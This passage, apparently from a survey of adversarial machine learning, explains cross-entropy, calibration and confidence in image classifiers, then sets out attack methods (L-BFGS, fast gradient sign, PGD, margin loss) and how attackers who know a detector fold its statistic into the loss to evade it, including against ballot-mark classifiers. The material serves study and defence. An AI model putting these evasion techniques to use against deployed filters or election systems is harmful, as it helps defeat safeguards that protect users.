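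The theorem covers deep networks only when a single layer is still learning and the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. Soudry and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to see whether the same pattern appears in practice. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and the validation images are ones the network did not train on.

| Epoch | Length of weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
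|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. As the logits grow, the loss on images that the network still gets wrong rises by more than the loss on the rest falls. Soudry and colleagues conclude that a rising validation loss need not mean a worse model, and recommend watching the error rate instead. That is good advice for anyone who uses only the predicted class, but the model did get worse for anyone who uses the probabilities.

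### When the margin comes out small

The theorem leaves out the intercept b, the constant that most linear classifiers add to the score. Software usually treats b as one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then tends towards the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², whereas a support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone. The two solutions can differ because a boundary far from the origin needs a large b.

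Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, built a theorem on this difference. They consider two separable classes whose points all lie in a flat slice of the input space, which mathematicians call an affine subspace. Along each direction k perpendicular to the slice, every point has the same coordinate, Δ_k. If γ is the largest achievable distance between the boundary and the nearest points, then cross-entropy training gives a distance of at most

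1/√(1/γ² + B² Σ_k Δ_k²)

where B is the intercept after rescaling the classifier so that the closest scores from opposite classes differ by 2.

Suppose one class is a point at (11, 1) and the other is a point at (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line at 10, which is 1 unit from each point. The second coordinate is the same for both points, so it carries no information about the class. Using only the first coordinate takes weights w = (1, 0) and an intercept b = −10, so ‖w‖² + b² is 101. Gradient descent instead approaches weights of (1, −5) and an intercept of −5, for a total of 51, because the constant second coordinate supplies part of the offset. This tilts the boundary until it passes only 0.196 from each point. An attacker can then change the first point's classification by raising its uninformative second coordinate from 1 to just over 1.2.

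Nar and colleagues argue that a slice with fewer dimensions makes a poor margin more likely, because the sum of the Δ_k² then has more terms. But B is itself a result of training, and it shrinks as the offsets grow. Moving both points in the example up or down changes the margin as follows:

| Second coordinate of both points | Weight on it | Intercept | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
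| 0 | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.99 | −9.9 | 0.71 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −0.99 | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | −0.10 | −0.001 | 0.995 |

The damage is greatest at a moderate offset and almost disappears at a large one. It is easy to avoid in a linear classifier, because subtracting the average from the data makes every Δ_k zero, and the bound then allows the full optimal margin.

To apply the theorem to neural networks, Nar and colleagues treat the outputs of the second-to-last layer as features fed to a final linear classifier. They trained a four-layer network to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. With gradient descent plus momentum, the features occupied only two dimensions. With Adam or batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network, 20 of the 84 dimensions held almost all the variance. But low dimension alone doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition for harm, because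 if the features lie in a subspace through the origin, every Δ_k is zero and the bound has no effect. The measurements give the number of dimensions but not the subspace's distance from the origin.

Their proposed remedy also casts doubt on the explanation. It applies the loss to differences between points of opposite classes, so the shared offsets cancel. They proved that, for linear classifiers, the logistic loss on these differences leads to the maximum margin, but in deep networks the same loss failed to give a large margin in the input space. They suggest that the earlier layers may turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features, so that a wide margin in the last layer gives little protection.

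In a test on planes and horses, a network trained with a squared-error loss on the differences reached 94.65% accuracy on clean test images, against 93.65% with cross-entropy, and two standard attacks had to change images much more to fool it. This version changed both the pairing and the shape of the loss, so the result doesn't show that offsets caused the weakness. Nar and colleagues also concede that poor margins are "not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss". Their theorem shows one way a poor margin can arise, but there is only weak evidence that this accounts for adversarial examples in deep networks.

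### Confidence on ordinary images

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. A bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8 has a gap of 10 percentage points.

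*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of that time were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the five-layer LeNet from 1998 had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet had a calibration error of 16.53%, and its confidence was well above its accuracy. Making networks deeper or wider, adding batch normalisation, or reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worsened calibration.

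Guo and colleagues' explanation of the link with network size fits the theory, though they don't claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, and a larger network can become more confident than a smaller one. In one CIFAR-100 run, the test loss rose late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

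Temperature scaling is further evidence that the size of the logits was the main problem. Guo and colleagues divided the logits by the temperature that minimised the cross-entropy on held-out images, and the calibration error of the 110-layer network fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. The network gets some held-out images wrong, so the held-out loss has a finite minimum, as in the example with eleven points.

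These results describe the networks of 2017, and later ones behave differently. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer designs such as the Vision Transformer were both more accurate and better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested a later generation on ImageNet and found that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an error of 3.8%. Temperature scaling cut these errors to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

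Underconfidence can even help on corrupted or unusual images. These tend to lower accuracy more than confidence, so the newer models' calibration errors often shrank on them. The pattern did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks of either generation were better calibrated than transformers. Training with cross-entropy therefore doesn't always end in overconfidence. Newer models often train with methods such as label smoothing that discourage extreme probabilities, which may partly explain their underconfidence. But the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes overconfidence as the usual direction of error.

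Some current classifiers are extremely confident. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured the margins of three image classifiers while studying how to stop competitors from copying a model through its outputs. They define the margin as the top logit minus the second-highest, whether or not the top class is correct.

| Classifier | Median confidence | Median probability left for all other classes | Margin at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Share of inputs with a margin below 1 |
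|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | Above 0.99999 | 0.0000008 | 3.9, 14.4, 21.0 | 2.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 1.1, 8.3, 17.0 | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.7, 5.5, 15.0 | 13.4% |

By the gradient formula, an untargeted attack on the median CIFAR-10 image starts with less than a millionth of its full weight if the prediction is correct. At a margin of 21, the combined gap is 18.8 even if all nine other classes are equally strong, which is still above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6. The top class's probability would therefore round to exactly 1 for at least a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images.

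Ullah and Khojasteh attribute the high confidence to the quality of the model, because the Tiny-ImageNet classifier is more confident than the CIFAR-100 one despite having twice as many classes. But the two classifiers also differ in their images, architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Whether high confidence is overconfidence depends on how often the predictions are right.

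Language models also train on cross-entropy, with the next piece of text as the class. The same words can have many continuations, so training on text pushes probabilities towards certainty less than training on photographs with one label each. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base language models, before any further tuning, are remarkably well calibrated about the meaning of their answers on four datasets. It explains this through the link between calibration and low loss that Błasiok and colleagues studied.

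Scale does not fix every kind of miscalibration, though. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compared the entropy of models' generated text with their loss on human text. The mismatch grew as the generated text got longer, and it was barely smaller in models with 70 billion parameters than in models with 0.5 billion.

### Confidence far from the training data

Cross-entropy depends only on the model's outputs for the training examples. The model's outputs for other inputs depend on how its architecture extends the fit. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input x by a growing number α makes a ReLU network's confidence in some class tend to 1.

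The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. When an input is scaled by a factor α, it stays in one region once α is large enough. Each logit then changes linearly with α, and the logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin. If the logits of two classes differ by 0.5α, confidence in the higher-scoring class is 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 10. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this rise.

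The mild condition is that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. The theorem assumes nothing about the training loss, so it holds even for a network with random weights. Hein and colleagues also proved a contrasting result for radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points. When such a network is trained with the same cross-entropy loss, its confidence far from the data approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. High confidence far from the data therefore results from the architecture, although the loss permits it.

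Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images, because pixel values have limits and so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the data. They therefore measured the confidence of trained networks on unrelated images. A CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.825 on smoothed random noise and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. A network for handwritten digits was less confident on noise, at 0.463, but still averaged 0.821 on handwritten letters.

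They also scaled up random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. After they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95% on each of the four ordinary networks.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class to the output layer and proves that this prevents a network's confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high far from the data. Such results do not address adversarial examples, which lie close to legitimate images.

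### Whether softmax measures uncertainty

Researchers still disagree about whether to read softmax outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, argue against it. They compare a ResNet-56's outputs for two CIFAR-100 images. The network classified one correctly with a confidence of 1.0 and misclassified the other with a confidence of 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. The confidences are almost equal, but ln Σ_k exp(z_k), a score computed from the raw logits, was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second.

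They used this score to improve conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of classes and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. For one standard variant on CIFAR-100, with a 95% guarantee, the average set shrank from 8.17 classes to 6.18. With a 90% guarantee, the average size stayed at 3.13.

The score has a theoretical weakness. Adding the same number to every logit changes the score but not the probabilities, so two networks with identical losses can give different scores. Akhavan Attar and colleagues show that the score tracks a density over images that the model implies, but the loss does not train that density to match real images. The case for using the score therefore depends on experiments like theirs.

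Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, defend softmax by connecting it to evidential learning, in which a network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities, which narrows as the total evidence grows. If exp(z_k) is the evidence for class k, the distribution's mean is exactly the softmax output. They also prove that, for sufficiently smooth losses, applying the loss to this mean approximates the full evidential loss, with an error that shrinks as the evidence grows.

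The logarithm of the total evidence is ln Σ_k exp(z_k), the same score that Akhavan Attar and colleagues use. The objection about adding a constant applies here too, because ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the average and does not constrain the total. Hayta and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that softmax fits the evidential form, but not that its total evidence is meaningful. Their experiment gives more practical support, since the simplified models, including softmax, did about as well as standard evidential models at withholding uncertain predictions on a set of spoken commands.

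*probly* (2026) compares methods on the same kind of task, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. An ordinary single network was highly competitive, though some ensemble methods beat it, and the evidential methods consistently did worse.

Much of the disagreement comes from using confidence for different purposes. Withholding uncertain predictions only requires that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Softmax ranks the two CIFAR-100 images correctly, and a cut-off of 0.999 would reject the mistake. Reading a confidence of 0.998 as a 99.8% chance of being right is a stronger claim, which requires calibration on that kind of input.

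## Attack experiments: from loss gradient to confident error

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attacker can use the same method to make adversarial examples by adjusting the image instead and leaving the weights unchanged.

### The penalty method

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a network assign an image x to a chosen wrong class t:

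minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f gives the predicted class. The condition f(x + r) = t is hard to optimise directly, because the predicted class stays the same under most small changes and then jumps. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the target class, which changes smoothly:

minimise c‖r‖ + CE_t(x + r), with the same limits on the pixels

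The first term keeps the change small, the second pulls the image towards the target class, and the number c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the image hardly changes and the attack fails, while if c is too small, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. The attacker therefore tries several values and keeps the smallest change that works. The paper describes this as a search for the smallest c, but in this formula the largest c that still succeeds gives the smallest change. The method is now known as the L-BFGS attack, after its optimisation algorithm, which uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves.

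Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every image and network they tried. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Another experiment compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. One network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, misclassified 1.64% of the test digits. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the digits, so the direction of a change affected accuracy far more than its size did.

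### One step along the sign of the gradient

Solving a separate optimisation problem for every image is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇CE_y(x))

Here y is the true class, and the gradient is with respect to the pixels. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this change would increase it the most of any change with an L∞ norm of at most ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of CE_t.

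Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at this rule through an argument about linear classifiers. Such a classifier computes a score w·x, and a change η to the input adds w·η to that score. If each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its own weight's sign, every pixel contributes a positive amount, and the total is

w·η = ε Σ|w_i| = εmn

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the effect on the score, although no single pixel changes any more than before.

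Suppose a two-class classifier gives an MNIST digit a score of 5 in favour of the correct class, which means a confidence of 0.993. If the image has 784 pixels, the weights average 0.05 in magnitude and ε is 0.25, an attacker can lower the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. The new score is −4.8, so the classifier gives the wrong class a confidence of 0.992.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same magnitude and each pixel moves up or down at random, the typical effect on the score is εm√n, or 0.35 in this example. The aligned change shifts the score √n times as much, or 28 times for an MNIST digit and about 388 times for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

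Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on several classifiers of the time, including maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate on adversarial examples | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
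| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. Because its score is linear, the single step is the strongest attack within the limit on perturbation size. On attacked MNIST images, the maxout network made somewhat fewer errors than the softmax classifier but was much more confident in them. Adversarial training removed most of the errors, but the network was still confident in those that remained.

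An ε of 0.25 lets each pixel change by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is easily visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits. The ε used for CIFAR-10 isn't directly comparable, because preprocessing rescaled those pixels to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

If the linear argument is right, training maxout networks on digits with random noise of up to ε per pixel should barely help against adversarial examples, since random noise hardly moves the score. Networks trained with one type of noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, and those trained with another misclassified 90.4%, with average confidences above 97%.

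### Many small steps and a projection

The gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at the far edge of the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore took several smaller steps in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), recalculating the gradient each time:

x_{k+1} = Clip(x_k + α sign(∇CE_y(x_k))), starting from x_0 = x

where α is the step size. The clipping returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and also keeps it within the valid brightness range. This is the basic iterative method.

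Their targeted version reduces the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains this choice by noting that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the predicted class from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute, which is a harmless mistake. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack makes the network mistake, for example, a dog for an aeroplane.

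Projected gradient descent, or PGD, adds a random starting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It has three parts:

1. Start at x_0 = x + u, where each entry of u is a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Take a step to v = x_k + α sign(∇CE_y(x_k)).
3. Set x_{k+1} to the allowed image closest to v, and return to part 2.

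Under an L∞ budget, the projection in part 3 is the same clipping as before. Under an L2 budget, it shrinks the whole change to length ε. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements the basic iterative method as PGD without the random start.

A small example shows how repeated steps can succeed where a single step fails. Let a and b be the changes to two pixels, with a budget of 0.3 for each, and suppose the true class's logit margin is

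3 − 10a − 10b + 30 max(0, a − 0.15)

The last term represents a ReLU unit that switches on when a passes 0.15. Up to that point, raising a lowers the margin, but beyond it raising a increases the margin. At the original image, both slopes are negative, so the one-step attack raises both pixels by 0.3. The margin is then 1.5, and the prediction is still correct. With steps of 0.1 and no random start, the iterated attack goes as follows:

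| Step | a | b | Margin | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

At step 3 the attack reverses direction on the first pixel, because the ReLU unit has switched on. At step 4 the second pixel would reach 0.4, but the projection returns it to 0.3. From then on, the first pixel alternates between 0.1 and 0.2. The best change is a = 0.15 and b = 0.3, with a margin of −1.5, and smaller steps would get closer to it.

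Repeated steps also worked better on real photographs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the one-step method caused errors on 63% to 69% of ImageNet images, with budgets from 2 to 32 out of 255. Increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference, which is consistent with a long step overshooting the region where the first gradient is informative. The iterated least-likely-class attack caused errors on more than 99% of images.

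Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor solutions. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, even though the altered images were about as far apart as random points within the budget. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss.

The clustering is good evidence that the starting point hardly matters on those networks. It is weaker evidence that PGD gets close to the highest possible loss, because a problem affecting every run, such as a gradient that has rounded to zero, would also cause clustering.

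### Whether linearity explains adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples. On this account, modern networks are vulnerable because they use nearly linear units, which are easier to train.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the argument. The effect of an aligned change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the original score w·x if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so the ratio between the two stays constant.

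They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine at each size. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing them to misclassify 99% of the digits required a change with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

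This objection does not affect the comparison with random noise. An aligned change is still √n times as effective as a random one, a factor of 28 for the small images and 200 for the large ones. But the aligned change has the same relative effect at both sizes, so the factor grows because random noise is less harmful in higher dimensions.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. To change the predicted class, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would then also see an image halfway between the classes. A classifier can therefore be linear and have thousands of inputs without having adversarial examples.

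Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to the angle of the decision boundary. Real images occupy a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, and a boundary can separate the classes correctly within that part while tilting very close to it. The two-point example for Nar and colleagues' theorem has such a boundary. Tanay and Griffin showed that, for linear classifiers, tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data barely vary can bring it ever closer to the images without reducing accuracy.

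In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, kept the boundary's tilt small, while weak regularisation let the classifier overfit by tilting the boundary. Their mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers, so the boundary-tilting account remains a hypothesis for deep networks.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples. They devised an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one linear region of a ReLU network to the next. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its one-step adversarial example would lie in the same region.

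Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line between the two crossed many regions. For normally trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a line of the same length in a random direction (interquartile range 0.99 to 1.76). These crossings matter only if the slopes differ between regions, so the researchers also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was more than 250%.

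The second measurement is more damaging because it means the gradient at the original image is a poor approximation over the length of the attack. Mądry and colleagues similarly found successful changes that pointed partly against the initial gradient. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions in networks trained to resist them than in ordinary networks. This fits poorly with Goodfellow and colleagues' expectation that resistance would come from more nonlinear models.

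The linear argument still explains why many tiny aligned changes can affect the output more than much larger random noise, and why a single gradient step so often works, but not why the decision boundary is so close to the input.

### How attackers set the confidence

Ozbulak and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 100 iterations of the sign method against a ResNet-50. On average, the probability of the original class fell from a high value towards zero, while that of the target class rose above 0.9. They report that other attack methods produced the same outcome at different speeds.

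The network's high confidence in the wrong class depends partly on when the attacker stops, since an attack that runs for a fixed number of steps usually continues well past the decision boundary. With two classes, if the attacker stops at the first error, that confidence is just over 0.5.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used an attack with a setting for how far the target class's logit should exceed the next highest. A lead of zero barely causes the misclassification, while a lead of 5 over a single other class gives a confidence of 0.993. Neither low nor high confidence is therefore inherent to adversarial examples.

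### Detecting adversarial inputs by their confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, tried the softmax output as one of three ways to detect attacks. They noted that attacks at the time often stopped when the target class reached about 50% probability. Classifiers are usually more confident than that on clean images, so the altered ones were easy to pick out.

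They then tested an attack that had to produce a typical softmax output, meaning one whose distance from a uniform distribution was close to the average for clean CIFAR-10 images. Without this restriction, every attack succeeded, with an average L2 change of 0.43. When the distance had to be within one standard deviation of the average, 83% succeeded, with an average change of 1.38. Within a quarter of a standard deviation, 70% succeeded, with an average change of 2.82. The detector made the attack harder, but Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that attackers could already bypass it.

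In a test from October 2026, described in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh ran ten-step PGD without early stopping against 14 CIFAR-10 networks and compared several detection scores. They report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random clean image gets a more trustworthy score than a random attacked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

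| Detection score | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Stability of the prediction under six mild edits | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Distance of internal features from the training data | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features under the same edits | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The edits were a slight rotation, blur, added noise, JPEG compression, and small changes in brightness and contrast. Confidence was worse than guessing at separating clean images from attacked ones, because it was usually higher on the attacked images. At a budget of 8/255, the clean image had the higher confidence in only about 2% of pairs.

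On clean images, confidence separated the same networks' correct predictions from their ordinary mistakes with an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.904 for stability under edits. A threshold that works for ordinary mistakes can therefore fail completely under attack.

A defender could reverse the rule and treat very high confidence as suspicious. That would raise the AUROC from 0.023 to 0.977 for this attack, but the attacker could respond by stopping sooner. *AEGIS* (2026) similarly criticizes older detectors for assuming that adversarial changes lower confidence, since an attacker who plans for the detector can keep it high.

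### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers who don't know that a detector exists, attackers who know its type but not its exact weights, and attackers who know everything about it. Six detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attackers who didn't know about them, and all ten failed against attackers with full knowledge.

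One of these defences trained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change to an image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the defence was weak even against an attacker who didn't know about it, since catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images.

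Ozbulak and colleagues later reached a more favourable conclusion about training networks to recognise attacks. They generated 200,000 adversarial ImageNet images with four methods and trained several networks to tell them from genuine photographs. The largest, a ResNet-152, identified 97% of the adversarial images and 99% of the genuine ones. AlexNet identified 64% and 81%. Images made with the sign method were the easiest to detect. But the attacks were not designed to evade the detectors, so the result doesn't contradict Carlini and Wagner's main finding.

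An attacker who knows the detector can include its detection statistic in the loss. In the tests for *USAD* (2026), a detector that compares a set of inputs with clean data, the attacker maximises the cross-entropy minus this statistic. Raising the cross-entropy produces the error, and lowering the statistic makes the altered images look like clean data to the detector.

Kalita and Singh built an attack of this kind against their stability score. It raises the loss for the true class and subtracts λ times a measure of how unstable the current prediction is under the six edits. The results at a budget of 4/255 were:

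| λ | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of the stability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can rarely both fool the network and keep its prediction stable. However, the formula itself may cause much of this conflict. Until the prediction changes, it is the true class, so the second term rewards keeping the edited images firmly in that class. This works against the first term, and at λ = 5 the second term has about five times the weight. An attacker could avoid the problem by choosing a wrong class in advance and making that class stable. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger objectives, and they do not claim that the detector is robust.

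Recent detectors mostly use more than the final confidence. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes sliding a mask across the image and measuring how much the confidence and predicted class fluctuate, because they fluctuate more for adversarial images. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses the network's internal activations. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the responses of models trained on both images and text. A version of this last detector trained only on PGD examples also performed well on four other types of attack.

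*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that copies an image and rounds each pixel in the copy to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret key. The detector then compares the original image's neighbours in the network's feature space with those of the rounded copy. Its accuracy was above 95% on 12 of 13 attacks and 85.7% on Gaussian blur.

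Against attackers who knew the method but not the key, accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%. The detectors of 2017 did much worse, but they faced fully informed attackers, so the results aren't directly comparable. The paper's theoretical guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the network responds near each image.

### From white-box tests to deployed systems

In white-box tests, the attacker has the network's weights, exact control over every pixel and as many attempts as needed. Someone attacking a deployed system may have none of these, and may have to build adversarial examples on a different network and hope the examples transfer to the target.

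Transfer rates vary widely. In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST tests, examples made for a network with 200 units per layer caused a network with 100 units per layer to misclassify 20.3% of digits, while examples made for the smaller network caused the larger one to misclassify only 6.6%. Mądry and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against white-box attacks and more than 64% accurate against transferred attacks.

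Many systems also receive images only through a camera. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that one-step adversarial changes still worked after being photographed, while iterated ones did not. Iterated attacks can therefore be weaker through a camera, even though they are stronger when the image is given directly to the model.

In other ways, laboratory tests make attacks look harder than they are. A real attacker doesn't have to stay within the experiment's perturbation budget. Someone trying to get a picture past an automatic filter may not care whether it looks slightly odd. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is weak evidence of how a model will handle rotated images, or a sticker that changes a few pixels completely.

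Attack success rates also don't measure how often a deployed system will receive an adversarial input, which strongly affects what share of a detector's alarms are false. Kaul and colleagues' detector was 97.8% accurate on PGD examples. If it were equally accurate on clean and adversarial images, and one input in 1,000 were adversarial, it would flag about 23 of every 1,000 inputs, and about 22 of those would be false alarms.

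## Comparisons of cross-entropy with other attack losses

Most of the attacks described so far use cross-entropy, but the same search works with any loss that favours a wrong prediction. To compare losses, researchers run the same attack on the same network, with the same budget and number of steps, and change only the loss. The loss that leaves the lowest robust accuracy makes the strongest attack.

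### The margin loss

The best-known alternative comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For a target class t, the attacker minimises

f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ)

The inner difference is the strongest other class's lead over the target, so it is positive until the target takes the lead and negative afterwards. The constant κ (kappa) sets the lead the attacker wants the target to have, and the loss stops falling once the target reaches it. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead maximises max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, the logit margin with its sign reversed.

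This loss doesn't use softmax, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident. The attacker can also tell from its sign whether the attack has worked. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) shows that the untargeted version is negative for every correct output and zero or higher for every wrong one, if ties count as errors. With more than two classes, no single value of cross-entropy separates correct outputs from wrong ones, as Robey's example showed.

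With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss both depend only on the gap between the two logits, and their gradients point in the same direction. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient should therefore work equally well with either loss, unless rounding interferes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such interference in classifiers that decide whether a ballot contains a mark. The classifiers' cross-entropy gradients were zero even though nobody had added a defence, and the margin loss avoided the problem.

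*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which a cross-entropy attack with a budget of 255/255 did not reduce one network's robust accuracy to zero, even after extensive tuning. That budget lets the attacker replace the image with any other image, so robust accuracy should fall to zero for any network that can output more than one class. The failure must therefore lie in the attack's search.

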